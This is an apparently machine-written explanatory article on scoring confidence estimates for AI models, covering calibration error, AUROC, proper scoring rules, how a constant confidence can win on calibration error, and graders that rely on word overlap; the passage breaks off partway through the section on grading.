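# Benchmark scores and practical reliability in research on model uncertainty

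## What confidence estimates are for and how they are scored

A confidence estimate is a number or phrase that expresses how likely a given answer is to be right. An uncertainty method is a procedure that produces these estimates for an AI model's outputs, and the field that studies such methods is called uncertainty quantification, or UQ. Researchers compare uncertainty methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A method can rank higher on a benchmark without becoming more useful to the people who rely on the model. Whether it becomes more useful depends on how those people use the estimates and what the scores measure.

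A company that uses a language model to answer customers' questions can send each draft answer straight to the customer or have a person check it first. Checking every draft would use up most of the savings, but without any checks every mistake would reach customers, so the company can send the high-confidence drafts directly and refer the rest to the checker. This is called selective prediction, which means acting only on answers whose confidence passes a threshold and rejecting or referring the others. If there is no checker, the model can abstain, or decline to answer, for example by replying that it does not know. Hospitals can use the same kind of number to set off an alarm when a patient's estimated risk gets too high. Sometimes there is no threshold, and a doctor or lawyer reads the percentage next to the AI's advice and decides how far to trust it.

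Software also acts on confidence. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that use it to decide when to revise an answer that the supplied documents may not support, ask the user what an ambiguous question means, or go back over a chain of reasoning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that when several AI agents work in sequence, one agent's overconfident mistake becomes the next agent's input.

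### Getting a number out of a language model

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and it computes a probability for each token as it goes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer) = p(token 1) · p(token 2 given token 1) · … · p(token T given all earlier tokens)

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens takes almost no extra compute, but the product shrinks with length. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, so a long answer looks doubtful just because it is long. Taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, brings the figure back to 0.95. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem with models that reason at length before they answer. The useful quantity is the probability of the final answer across all the chains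 of reasoning the model might have written, but there are far too many chains to add up. The probability of the answer given the one chain the model did write is easy to obtain but too high, because once the reasoning has arrived at 42, the answer "42" is nearly certain, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the most common answer appears. If it appears in seven of ten replies, the confidence is 0.7. With free text, software first has to group the replies by meaning, since "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation required, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 1.

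Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tried this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics problems. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but 65.1% of its answers were right. However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite other work in which models trained to follow instructions stated percentages that matched their accuracy better than their token probabilities did.

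The last common approach is a trained probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Researchers train the probe on past answers labeled right or wrong, so that it learns which activation patterns tend to precede mistakes. This requires both the labels and access to the model's activations, and customers of a closed commercial system usually lack that access.

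These signals can differ for the same answer. A model's token probabilities may be accurate while its stated percentages are far off, or the reverse, and a customer sees only the text. A benchmark result for one signal is therefore weak evidence about another.

The doubt behind the number also has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own limits, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the world, and no better model removes it: the next toss of a fair coin, or "When did the king die?" with no king named. Given several models, arithmetic can separate the two. Suppose ten models each give 50% to heads. Each is unsure, and they agree with one another. Now suppose five models are certain of one answer and five are certain of the other. The average is again 50%, but all of the doubt now comes from their disagreement. Gillis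 and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the general formula:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each model's prediction) + MI

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and MI is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model. The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and MI is the epistemic part. In both examples the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric for the coin and all of it epistemic for the divided models. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same uncertainty can move from one category to the other when the model gets more information. The split still matters to the company, because a better document may fix ignorance, but only asking the customer can resolve ambiguity. A single confidence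 figure combines the two kinds of uncertainty, and so do the standard scores.

### The standard scores

For each answer, all of these scores use a confidence p between 0 and 1 and a mark y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The grader that assigns the mark may be a rule, another model or a person.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of it is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (often ten, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

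ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number of all answers. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence estimate to rank right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. If you drew one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence, AUROC is the share of such bets you would win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, Liang and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A probe that used only the meanings of sampled answers reached 0.871, and one that also used token probabilities and internal activations reached 0.908. AUROC depends only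 on the order of the confidences, so halving or squaring all of them doesn't change it.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and mark, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probabilities. If an answer is right with probability q and the method reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest at p = q, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score.

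Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is proper as well. It charges −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, averaged over all answers:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is at most 1. The NLL penalty is 3.0 for a wrong answer given with 0.95 confidence, 4.6 at 0.99, and infinite at full certainty.

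### Ten answers, three methods

Suppose a model answers ten questions, six correctly and four incorrectly, and three uncertainty methods each give a confidence estimate for every answer.

| Method | Confidence in the 6 right answers | Confidence in the 4 wrong answers | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.374 | 1 | 0.361 | 1.20 |
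| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

Method A assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Its calibration is perfect because 60% of the answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because all 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties. Method B separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but is far too confident. Both of its confidence values fall into the top bin, where average confidence is 0.974 and accuracy is 0.6, so its calibration error is 0.374. Method C separates the answers just as well, but its confidence is 0.2 too low on the right answers and 0.3 too high on the wrong ones.

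A scores best on ECE, B and C tie for best on AUROC, and C scores best on the Brier score and NLL. B comes last on three of the four metrics. A benchmark's organisers could rank any of the three first by choosing which metric to report.

*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, and these terms show where the differences between the methods come from. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the model is right and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three methods. Resolution, which is subtracted from the sum of the other two terms, measures how far a method sorts the answers into groups of different accuracy. It is 0 for A and 0.24 for both B and C. The calibration term is 0 for A, 0.361 for B and 0.06 for C, so B and C differ only in calibration.

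ECE also depends on the bins. If all ten answers go into one wide bin, C's average confidence equals its accuracy of 0.6, so its ECE drops from 0.24 to 0. With bins fine enough to separate 0.95 from 0.99, B's ECE rises slightly, to 0.386. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their binning. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both ECE and AUROC because of the degenerate case that Method A illustrates, in which ECE is zero but AUROC is 0.5.

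Suppose the company can check an answer for 1 euro, that a check catches every error, and that a wrong answer costs 3 euros if it reaches a customer. Sending an answer that has probability p of being right has an expected cost of 3(1 − p) euros, so the company should send it unchecked whenever p is above two thirds. With Method A, all ten answers are checked, for 10 euros. With Method B, all ten go to customers, and the four wrong ones cost 12 euros. With Method C, the six right answers go to customers and the four wrong ones are checked, for 4 euros. If a wrong answer costs 10 euros instead, the threshold rises to 0.9. Method B then costs 40 euros, while A and C cost 10 each, because C gives the six right answers a confidence of only 0.8 and they are now checked unnecessarily.

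*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) uses measures that fit this kind of decision: the share of cases that skip review, their accuracy, the share of would-be errors that review catches, and the share of wrong decisions that escape review. At the two-thirds threshold, Method C skips review for 60% of the answers, all of them correct, so no errors escape review. Method B skips review for every answer, so all four errors go unreviewed, even though its AUROC is perfect.

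B's failure can be fixed, but researchers disagree about how much weight that deserves. If the company keeps past answers with known outcomes, it will notice that 0.97 separates the right ones from the wrong ones, set its threshold there, and pay 4 euros. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC for roughly this reason. Stated percentages are often on the wrong scale, and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a handful of values, but either may still put the answers in the right order. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense hold that ranking is less useful in deployment than confidence values that match how often the answers are right. Much depends on whether the user can tune a threshold on labelled answers of the kind that will come in later. A large firm with a log of past cases can do this, but a patient who reads "95% sure" on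 a screen has no such answers to use.

The right score depends on how the confidence estimates will be used. A review team that can read exactly four drafts in ten needs the worst four ranked first, so only ranking matters and B is as good as C. A risk–coverage curve suits this use because it plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share of answers accepted. At 60% coverage, B and C have no errors, while A, which can only pick at random, has a 40% error rate. A manager forecasting next month's complaints needs only the average confidence to be right, and even Method A meets that requirement. When a cost determines the threshold or a person reads the number, the confidence must be both informative and on the right scale, and a proper scoring rule comes closest to testing for both.

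Real methods also rank differently on AUROC and ECE. On Hobelsberger and colleagues' mathematics problems, plain token probability had the best AUROC (0.838, with an ECE of 0.104), while a hybrid of token probability and sample agreement had the best ECE (0.081, with an AUROC of 0.786). *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight uncertainty methods on twelve models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. The probability of the chosen option's letter was among the best discriminators on eleven of the twelve models, but among the worst calibrated on several. On the open model Molmo-72B, it had an AUROC of 0.598 and an ECE of 0.346, while a method that measures how widely ten sampled answers vary had an AUROC of 0.550 and an ECE of 0.108. Both AUROCs are too close to chance (0.5) to be reassuring in clinical use.

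A tuned threshold also works only while new cases resemble the ones it was tuned on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or tune a method and the data it is used on. Fazla and colleagues created such a shift by replacing the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply but the uncertainty estimates hardly changed, so a threshold set on the original questions would have let the new errors through. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude from earlier work on image classifiers that, in general, good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour under shift.

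### When the score becomes the target

A rough proxy becomes harmful when people compete on it. Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

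El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, put this into a small model. Let G be the true goal, M the measure, and ξ the discrepancy between them, independent of G:

M = G + ξ

Choosing the candidates with the highest M selects for high values of both G and ξ. If both are normally distributed, the damage is mild. With a correlation of 0.9 between M and G, a candidate that scores 1 unit above average is on average 0.81 units above average in G, and the other 0.19 comes from ξ. At 3 units, the split is 2.43 to 0.57. The top scorer is still the best bet, but the higher its score, the more that score overstates its merit. If extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme merit, the problem is worse, and among the top scorers a higher M can go with a lower G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that in such cases selecting more strictly than the top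 49% can backfire when the correlation is 0.9, as can selecting more strictly than the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Readers cannot tell from a ranking alone which case applies, and a field that keeps only the top few of many methods selects very strictly.

This kind of selection is only one way that optimising a measure can fail to serve the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the simplest, the regressional kind, with a basketball team that drafts its players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. In the extremal kind, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. For example, a lower ECE may well go with more useful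 confidence among methods designed to spot errors, but this relationship fails at the extreme of zero, which Method A reaches. In the causal kind, somebody changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Rescaling a method's numbers until they match the accuracy on a benchmark improves its ECE but doesn't change how it ranks right and wrong answers. The adversarial kind requires a person or program with its own aim, such as a developer who tunes to the test to get the top place.

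*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists familiar ways in which pressure affects benchmark scores, including training on public data that contain the test items, selective reporting, and tuning towards raters' tastes. Pressure to raise one score can also worsen a quality that nobody measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The earlier GPT-4 report did, and it showed that training on human feedback made calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as illustrative rather than exhaustive, but it fits their explanation that training improves what developers measure.

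### Three places where the link can break

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of validity that a benchmark can lack. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the thing the test is meant to measure. Ecological validity is the degree to which test results carry over to the situations in which people use the system. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

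The missing statistics matter when the gap between methods is small. In a test on 200 cases, *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.851 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.90) for GPT-5.5 used directly and 0.831 for a simple regression on word frequencies run through the study's own pipeline. The intervals overlap, so a ranking based on those two figures would mostly reflect chance.

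A benchmark score for confidence estimates can fail to reflect their practical value because of problems at any of three layers, one of which is the metric. In the ten-answer example above, Method A wins on ECE even though nothing is wrong with the questions or the marks. A constant confidence can also win on calibration error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Scores also depend on the grader and the data. Every score in the table assumes that the answers were marked correctly. If the grader compares strings of characters, it might mark one of the six right answers wrong because the model wrote "10 cents" where the key has "$0.10". Method C's AUROC would then fall from 1 to 0.9 and Method A's ECE would rise from 0 to 0.1, though no confidence estimate had changed. Liang and colleagues find that papers often leave their rule for correctness unstated, use different rules,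 and then compare the results as if the rules were the same. The choice of questions matters as much. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators, where the numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Success there would not predict success with larger numbers. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) separates realistic content from realistic style, since a test question can raise a problem that real users have in words that no user would type.

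A confidence estimate can be well calibrated, separate right answers from wrong ones, and be scored fairly on data like those of the workplace, yet still not improve anyone's decisions. An alarm based on the estimate may sound after the nurse has already acted. A reviewer may approve every answer with a high score, or be too busy to check the answers flagged for review. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds sure and double-check a right one that sounds hesitant, so the wording around a percentage can matter as much as the percentage itself. To measure these effects, an evaluation has to include the people who use the estimate and record what they decide with and without it.

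## A constant confidence that wins on calibration error

In the ten-answer example, Method A achieved a perfect ECE by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy. The same trick appears in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019), which showed that a classification problem typically has infinitely many calibrated models, including one that ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequency of each class. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) turned the idea into a working procedure and found that it had a lower calibration error than any of the standard methods for correcting a model's confidence that it was compared with.

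Chidambaram and Ge call the procedure mean replacement recalibration. A developer sets aside some labelled data, measures the model's accuracy on it, and reports that figure as the confidence for every later answer. The model's answers stay the same, so its test accuracy doesn't change. If it got 85% right on the held-out data, it now gives 85% confidence to both a clear photograph of a zebra and an unrecognizable blur.

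All the answers then fall into one bin, and the formula for ECE shrinks to a single difference:

ECE = | accuracy on the test data − accuracy on the held-out data |

Both figures estimate the same quantity, so they differ only through sampling noise. At about 85% accuracy, with 10,000 held-out images and 40,000 test images, that noise produces an average difference of about 0.3 percentage points.

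### The ImageNet experiment

Chidambaram and Ge used those sample sizes. They tested a vision transformer (a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches) on ImageNet photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. They compared the constant with three established corrections, all fitted on the same 10,000 images.

The most widely used correction is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label before it turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature:

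p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Here z_j is the logit of label j. With three labels and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top label gets a probability of 0.87 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Changing T doesn't change how the labels rank for each image, so accuracy stays the same. Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out data.

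Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on the held-out data, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function for the same purpose. With many labels, researchers usually correct each label separately and then recombine the results. This can change which label has the highest confidence and so lower accuracy.

These are Chidambaram and Ge's results, with all values multiplied by 100. Smooth ECE is a version of ECE without bins.

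| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Smooth ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 85.14 | 9.42 | 9.44 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 2.60 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | 4.03 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | 4.48 | infinite | 24.13 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

The constant's ECE is about a fourteenth of temperature scaling's, but its NLL is more than twice the uncorrected model's. A reader who saw only the accuracy and ECE columns would choose the constant.

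Chidambaram and Ge found the same pattern with three other networks on ImageNet and with a smaller network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled pictures. The constant had the lowest ECE each time, between 0.07 and 0.34, but its NLL was always worse than the uncorrected model's.

The jump in NLL comes partly from the constant confidence and partly from the crude way Chidambaram and Ge filled in probabilities for the labels the model did not choose. In this experiment, NLL and the Brier score use the probabilities of all 1,000 labels, so Chidambaram and Ge split the remaining probability evenly among the other 999. When the model is right, the penalty is −ln 0.8514, or 0.16. When it is wrong, the true label has a probability of 0.1486/999, about 0.00015, and the penalty is 8.8. The weighted average is 1.447, which matches the table's 144.66 when multiplied by 100, and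 nine tenths of it comes from the wrong answers. If the score used only the confidence in the chosen label, the constant's NLL would be 0.42. A developer who kept the model's own proportions among the other labels would probably avoid part of the penalty, and Chidambaram and Ge warn of subtler versions that handle those labels more cleverly.

The procedure matters because many researchers do not report a score that exposes it. Chidambaram and Ge list influential papers, each with at least 100 citations, that report mainly ECE and accuracy. The 2017 study by Guo and colleagues, which introduced temperature scaling, reports only ECE in its main text and leaves NLL to the appendix. A 2021 reassessment by Minderer and colleagues also concentrates on accuracy and ECE. Thulasidasan and colleagues (2019) studied mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, and reported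 only accuracy, ECE and a related measure of overconfidence. Two papers on combining several networks, by Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Wen and colleagues (2021), used accuracy, ECE and variants of ECE. Two early studies of language models, by Jiang and colleagues and by Desai and Durrett (both 2020), used accuracy and ECE. Chidambaram and Ge do not dispute these papers' advances, and they note that later work has confirmed many of the findings.

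### Changing how the error is computed

One response is to look for a better measure of calibration, since ECE has well-documented faults. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration of these faults by correcting one CIFAR-10 network with eight methods and ranking the results under 32 versions of calibration error. The versions differed, for example, in whether bins had equal widths or equal numbers of predictions, and in whether each label had its own bins. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one version. Temperature scaling came first under ordinary ECE but seventh under a version with equal-count bins for each label. Isotonic regression came first under three versions and last under seven.

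The number of bins also affected the rankings. Nixon and colleagues varied it from 10 to 50 and measured how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.37 for equal-width bins and 0.59 for equal-count bins.

They also constructed a case in which errors cancel. A model gives 450 wrong answers a confidence of 0.52 and 550 right answers a confidence of 0.58. With ten bins, both groups fall in the same bin, where average confidence is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. With twenty bins, a boundary at 0.55 separates the groups, and ECE rises to 0.465.

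Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, has no bin boundaries. At each confidence level, it averages the difference between mark and confidence, giving the most weight to answers with confidence near that level. It then averages the absolute values of these results across levels. A bandwidth replaces the bin width and sets how quickly the weights fall off. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as an advantage that users need not choose the bandwidth. An automatic search finds the value at which the bandwidth equals the smooth ECE itself. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, instead fixes the bandwidth at 0.05 to make its results easier to compare with older ones.

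Smooth ECE also has a known relation to the distance from calibration, which is how far a method's confidences are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated method. For a fixed bandwidth σ:

distance − σ ≤ smooth ECE ≤ (1 + 1/σ) × distance

At σ = 0.05, the factor on the right is 21. If the distance is 0.001, smooth ECE is at most 0.021, wherever the confidences lie.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) describes a more basic problem with estimating calibration error. A method may give every answer a slightly different confidence, which leaves at most one answer at each level, so accuracy could swing up and down between neighbouring levels undetected. No estimate of the true calibration error can therefore be reliable for every possible pattern of accuracy. For a method whose confidences cover a range around 0.5, the worst-case bias in the squared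 version of ECE is at least 0.125, however large the sample.

Their alternative, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies each answer's error by that of the next answer, and averages the products:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y_i − p_i)(y_(i+1) − p_(i+1))

If the confidences are right, the errors of neighbours are unrelated and their products average about zero. If a stretch of answers is overconfident, neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign and the average is positive. The average's expected value never exceeds the true squared error, and is only slightly below it unless accuracy varies wildly with confidence. In Nixon and colleagues' cancelling example, rankECE is 0.218 and the true squared error is 0.219, while the squared error from ten bins is about 0.00001.

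The constant still has a low error under these newer measures, because they estimate calibration more accurately and the constant is calibrated. Its smooth ECE on ImageNet was 0.18, the same as its ordinary ECE, and its rankECE would be close to zero too.

Ordinary ECE can even give a constant confidence a better score than a method that distinguishes likely from unlikely answers. Suppose 50 answers each have a 30% chance of being right, another 50 each have a 70% chance, and a method correctly identifies each answer's chance. If it reports these probabilities, chance variation in the two bins gives it an expected ECE of about 0.052. If it reports 0.5 for all 100 answers, some of the variation cancels and the expected ECE falls to about 0.037. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) and *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) construct measures that remove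 this incentive to misreport. The basic technique is to square the total error in each bin. The variances of independent outcomes add up to the same sum however they are grouped, so merging bins no longer helps. In the example, the informed method and the constant then tie, so the method gets no credit for separating the two groups.

### Whether better calibration catches more errors

Few developers would deploy a constant confidence, but ordinary calibration methods can also lower ECE without making mistakes easier to catch. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested five training techniques known to improve calibration, along with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE of a 110-layer network from 4.14% to 2.97%, but AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct label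 slightly less than 100%, lowered AUROC to 0.819. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies easily, cut ECE to 1.60% and left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.907. A different network showed similar drops in AUROC on ImageNet.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to the way these techniques reduce overconfidence, which is by lowering confidence in all answers together. Average confidence then matches accuracy better, but right answers lose some warranted confidence, and their scores overlap more with those of wrong answers.

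The harm is less uniform than suggested by the paper's headline finding that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for spotting mistakes. With the threshold set to pass 95% of the right answers, 45.0% of the wrong answers also pass with the original 110-layer network and 41.2% with the mixup version. Mixup did slightly better there, though the figures varied by about 2.5 points between training runs. A method can also improve both calibration and the ability to spot mistakes. Zhu and colleagues' own method, which looks for network weights that can change a little without changing the predictions much, lowered ECE to 0.50% and raised AUROC to 0.938 on the same network. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), extended the criticism to methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data, many of which also made it harder to spot ordinary mistakes.

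Early evidence on temperature scaling conflicted. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a temperature fitted on validation data made error detection slightly worse, and even the best temperature for the test data barely helped. Galil and colleagues (2023) found that temperature scaling could improve selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show why the effect can go either way but is usually small. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the labels within one image, but it can change the order of confidences between images. Suppose one image has a single rival label 1 logit below the top label, and another has 999 rivals, each 8 logits below. At T = 1, the top labels get confidences of 0.73 and 0.75. At T = 2, they get 0.62 and 0.05, so the first image now has the higher confidence.

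Rabanser and Papernot then compared three networks on CIFAR-100 with an ideal selector that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. Temperature scaling lowered ECE on all three but left their distance from the ideal largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because it changed which answers got high confidence. Their main experiments used images and synthetic data, with only a preliminary test on language models. But a correction that keeps answers in the same order of confidence cannot improve the ranking for any kind of model. Histogram binning can make the ranking worse, because it gives whole groups of answers the same confidence and a reviewer then has to choose among them at random. A lower ECE after such a correction is no evidence that a review team will catch more mistakes.

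### Accuracy alone can move calibration error

ECE can also improve because a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and gets 8% of a hard test right. Its ECE is 82 points. If a stronger model also assigns 90% to every answer but gets 74% right, its ECE is 16 points. Both models have an AUROC of 0.5, as does any model with constant confidence.

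Conversely, a model that always gives 90% confidence looks worse calibrated on a harder test, although its behaviour is the same. Comparisons of ECE between models or tests should therefore also report accuracy and a measure of discrimination. When researchers compare uncertainty methods on the same answers from the same model, accuracy is fixed, so this particular problem doesn't arise.

### Reporting a proper score beside ECE

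Chidambaram and Ge recommend that every paper on calibration report a proper score, such as NLL or the Brier score, and split it into two parts. For the Brier score of a single confidence p, with a as the accuracy among answers that have that confidence, the split is:

Brier = average of (a − p)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first part is the calibration error in squared form. The second is the sharpness gap, which shrinks as a method sorts the answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. It equals the uncertainty minus the resolution in the three-part split of the Brier score. For a constant confidence at 85% accuracy, the calibration part is close to 0 and the sharpness gap is about 0.127. Chidambaram and Ge prove that a fully calibrated model's expected score is never worse than that of a model that always predicts the overall class frequencies.

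They advise researchers to start with the score that the model was trained on and take the calibration part from it. For the Brier score, this gives squared ECE. Their diagrams plot accuracy against confidence. A band around the curve shows the sharpness gap, and a second curve shows how many answers have each confidence level. The second curve matters because good calibration at 20% confidence is of little use if the model almost never assigns 20%.

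AUROC would also expose the constant confidence, as Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge, but they prefer proper scores because these take little computation on the full set of labels. They object to scoring only the chosen label's confidence, a practice they found in a study of language models by Tian and colleagues (2023). With 1,000 labels, a model could choose a wrong one every time with a confidence just above 0.001, and its Brier score on confidence alone would be almost perfect. This objection is strong for comparing models, because the score hides that one of them is always wrong, but weaker for comparing uncertainty methods on the same answers. Free text also rarely has a full list of alternatives to score.

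A constant confidence can still beat other methods on a proper score. In the ImageNet table, histogram binning and isotonic regression sometimes give the true label a probability of zero, which makes their NLL infinite, so the constant beats both on NLL. In the ten-answer example, Method A's constant had a better Brier score than Method B, even though Method B ranked the answers perfectly and needed only a better scale. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that proper scores can also disagree about which model is better.

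The split does not remove the influence of accuracy either. For the model that always says 90%, the Brier score improves from 0.746 at 8% accuracy to 0.218 at 74%. Its sharpness gap worsens from 0.074 to 0.192, because outcomes are harder to predict when the model is right about three quarters of the time than when it is nearly always wrong. Resolution is zero in both cases, so it is the figure to compare when accuracy differs. The calibration part still needs bins or smoothing, and Chidambaram and Ge found that too wide a bandwidth could change the ranking of the methods.

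Low ECE is still the right aim when the ranking is already good and people use the confidence value itself, for example to forecast next month's complaints or to set a threshold based on costs. Even a calibrated constant helps a little with such a threshold, because people can use it to work out whether checking everything or checking nothing is cheaper. If 85% of drafts are correct, a check costs 1 euro and a mistake costs 3 euros, then sending 100 drafts unchecked costs about 45 euros and checking them all costs 100.

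## Hallucination detectors graded by word overlap

AUROC shows when a method gives every answer the same confidence, but its calculation assumes that the answers were graded correctly. Grading labelled photographs only requires comparing two labels, but a language model answers in free text, so the grader has to decide whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. Most researchers use software for this, and for years much of that software counted shared words. When researchers switched to graders that agree better with human judgments, some uncertainty methods lost most of their advantage over chance, and the ranking of the methods changed.

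Papers often present these methods as hallucination detectors. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement, and the detectors flag answers that the model seems uncertain about.

### How word overlap becomes a mark

A model answers questions that have short reference answers, from a dataset such as TriviaQA (trivia questions) or NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google). A grader compares each answer with the reference and marks it right or wrong. The uncertainty method gives each answer a confidence score without seeing the reference. AUROC then measures how well these scores rank the answers marked right above those marked wrong.

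A popular grader is ROUGE-L, one of a family of measures that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for scoring automatic summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has m words, then:

precision = m / number of words in the model's answer

recall = m / number of words in the reference

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

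AUROC needs a yes or no, so researchers choose a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, and count every answer that reaches it as right.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) shows how word overlap can reject a correct answer and accept a wrong one. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model named the author and the correct year in a twelve-word sentence. The reference answer was just "1813". Recall is 1 but precision is 1/12, so F1 is 0.15 and the answer counts as wrong. Another model said a television season had "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the answer passes at a threshold of 0.3.

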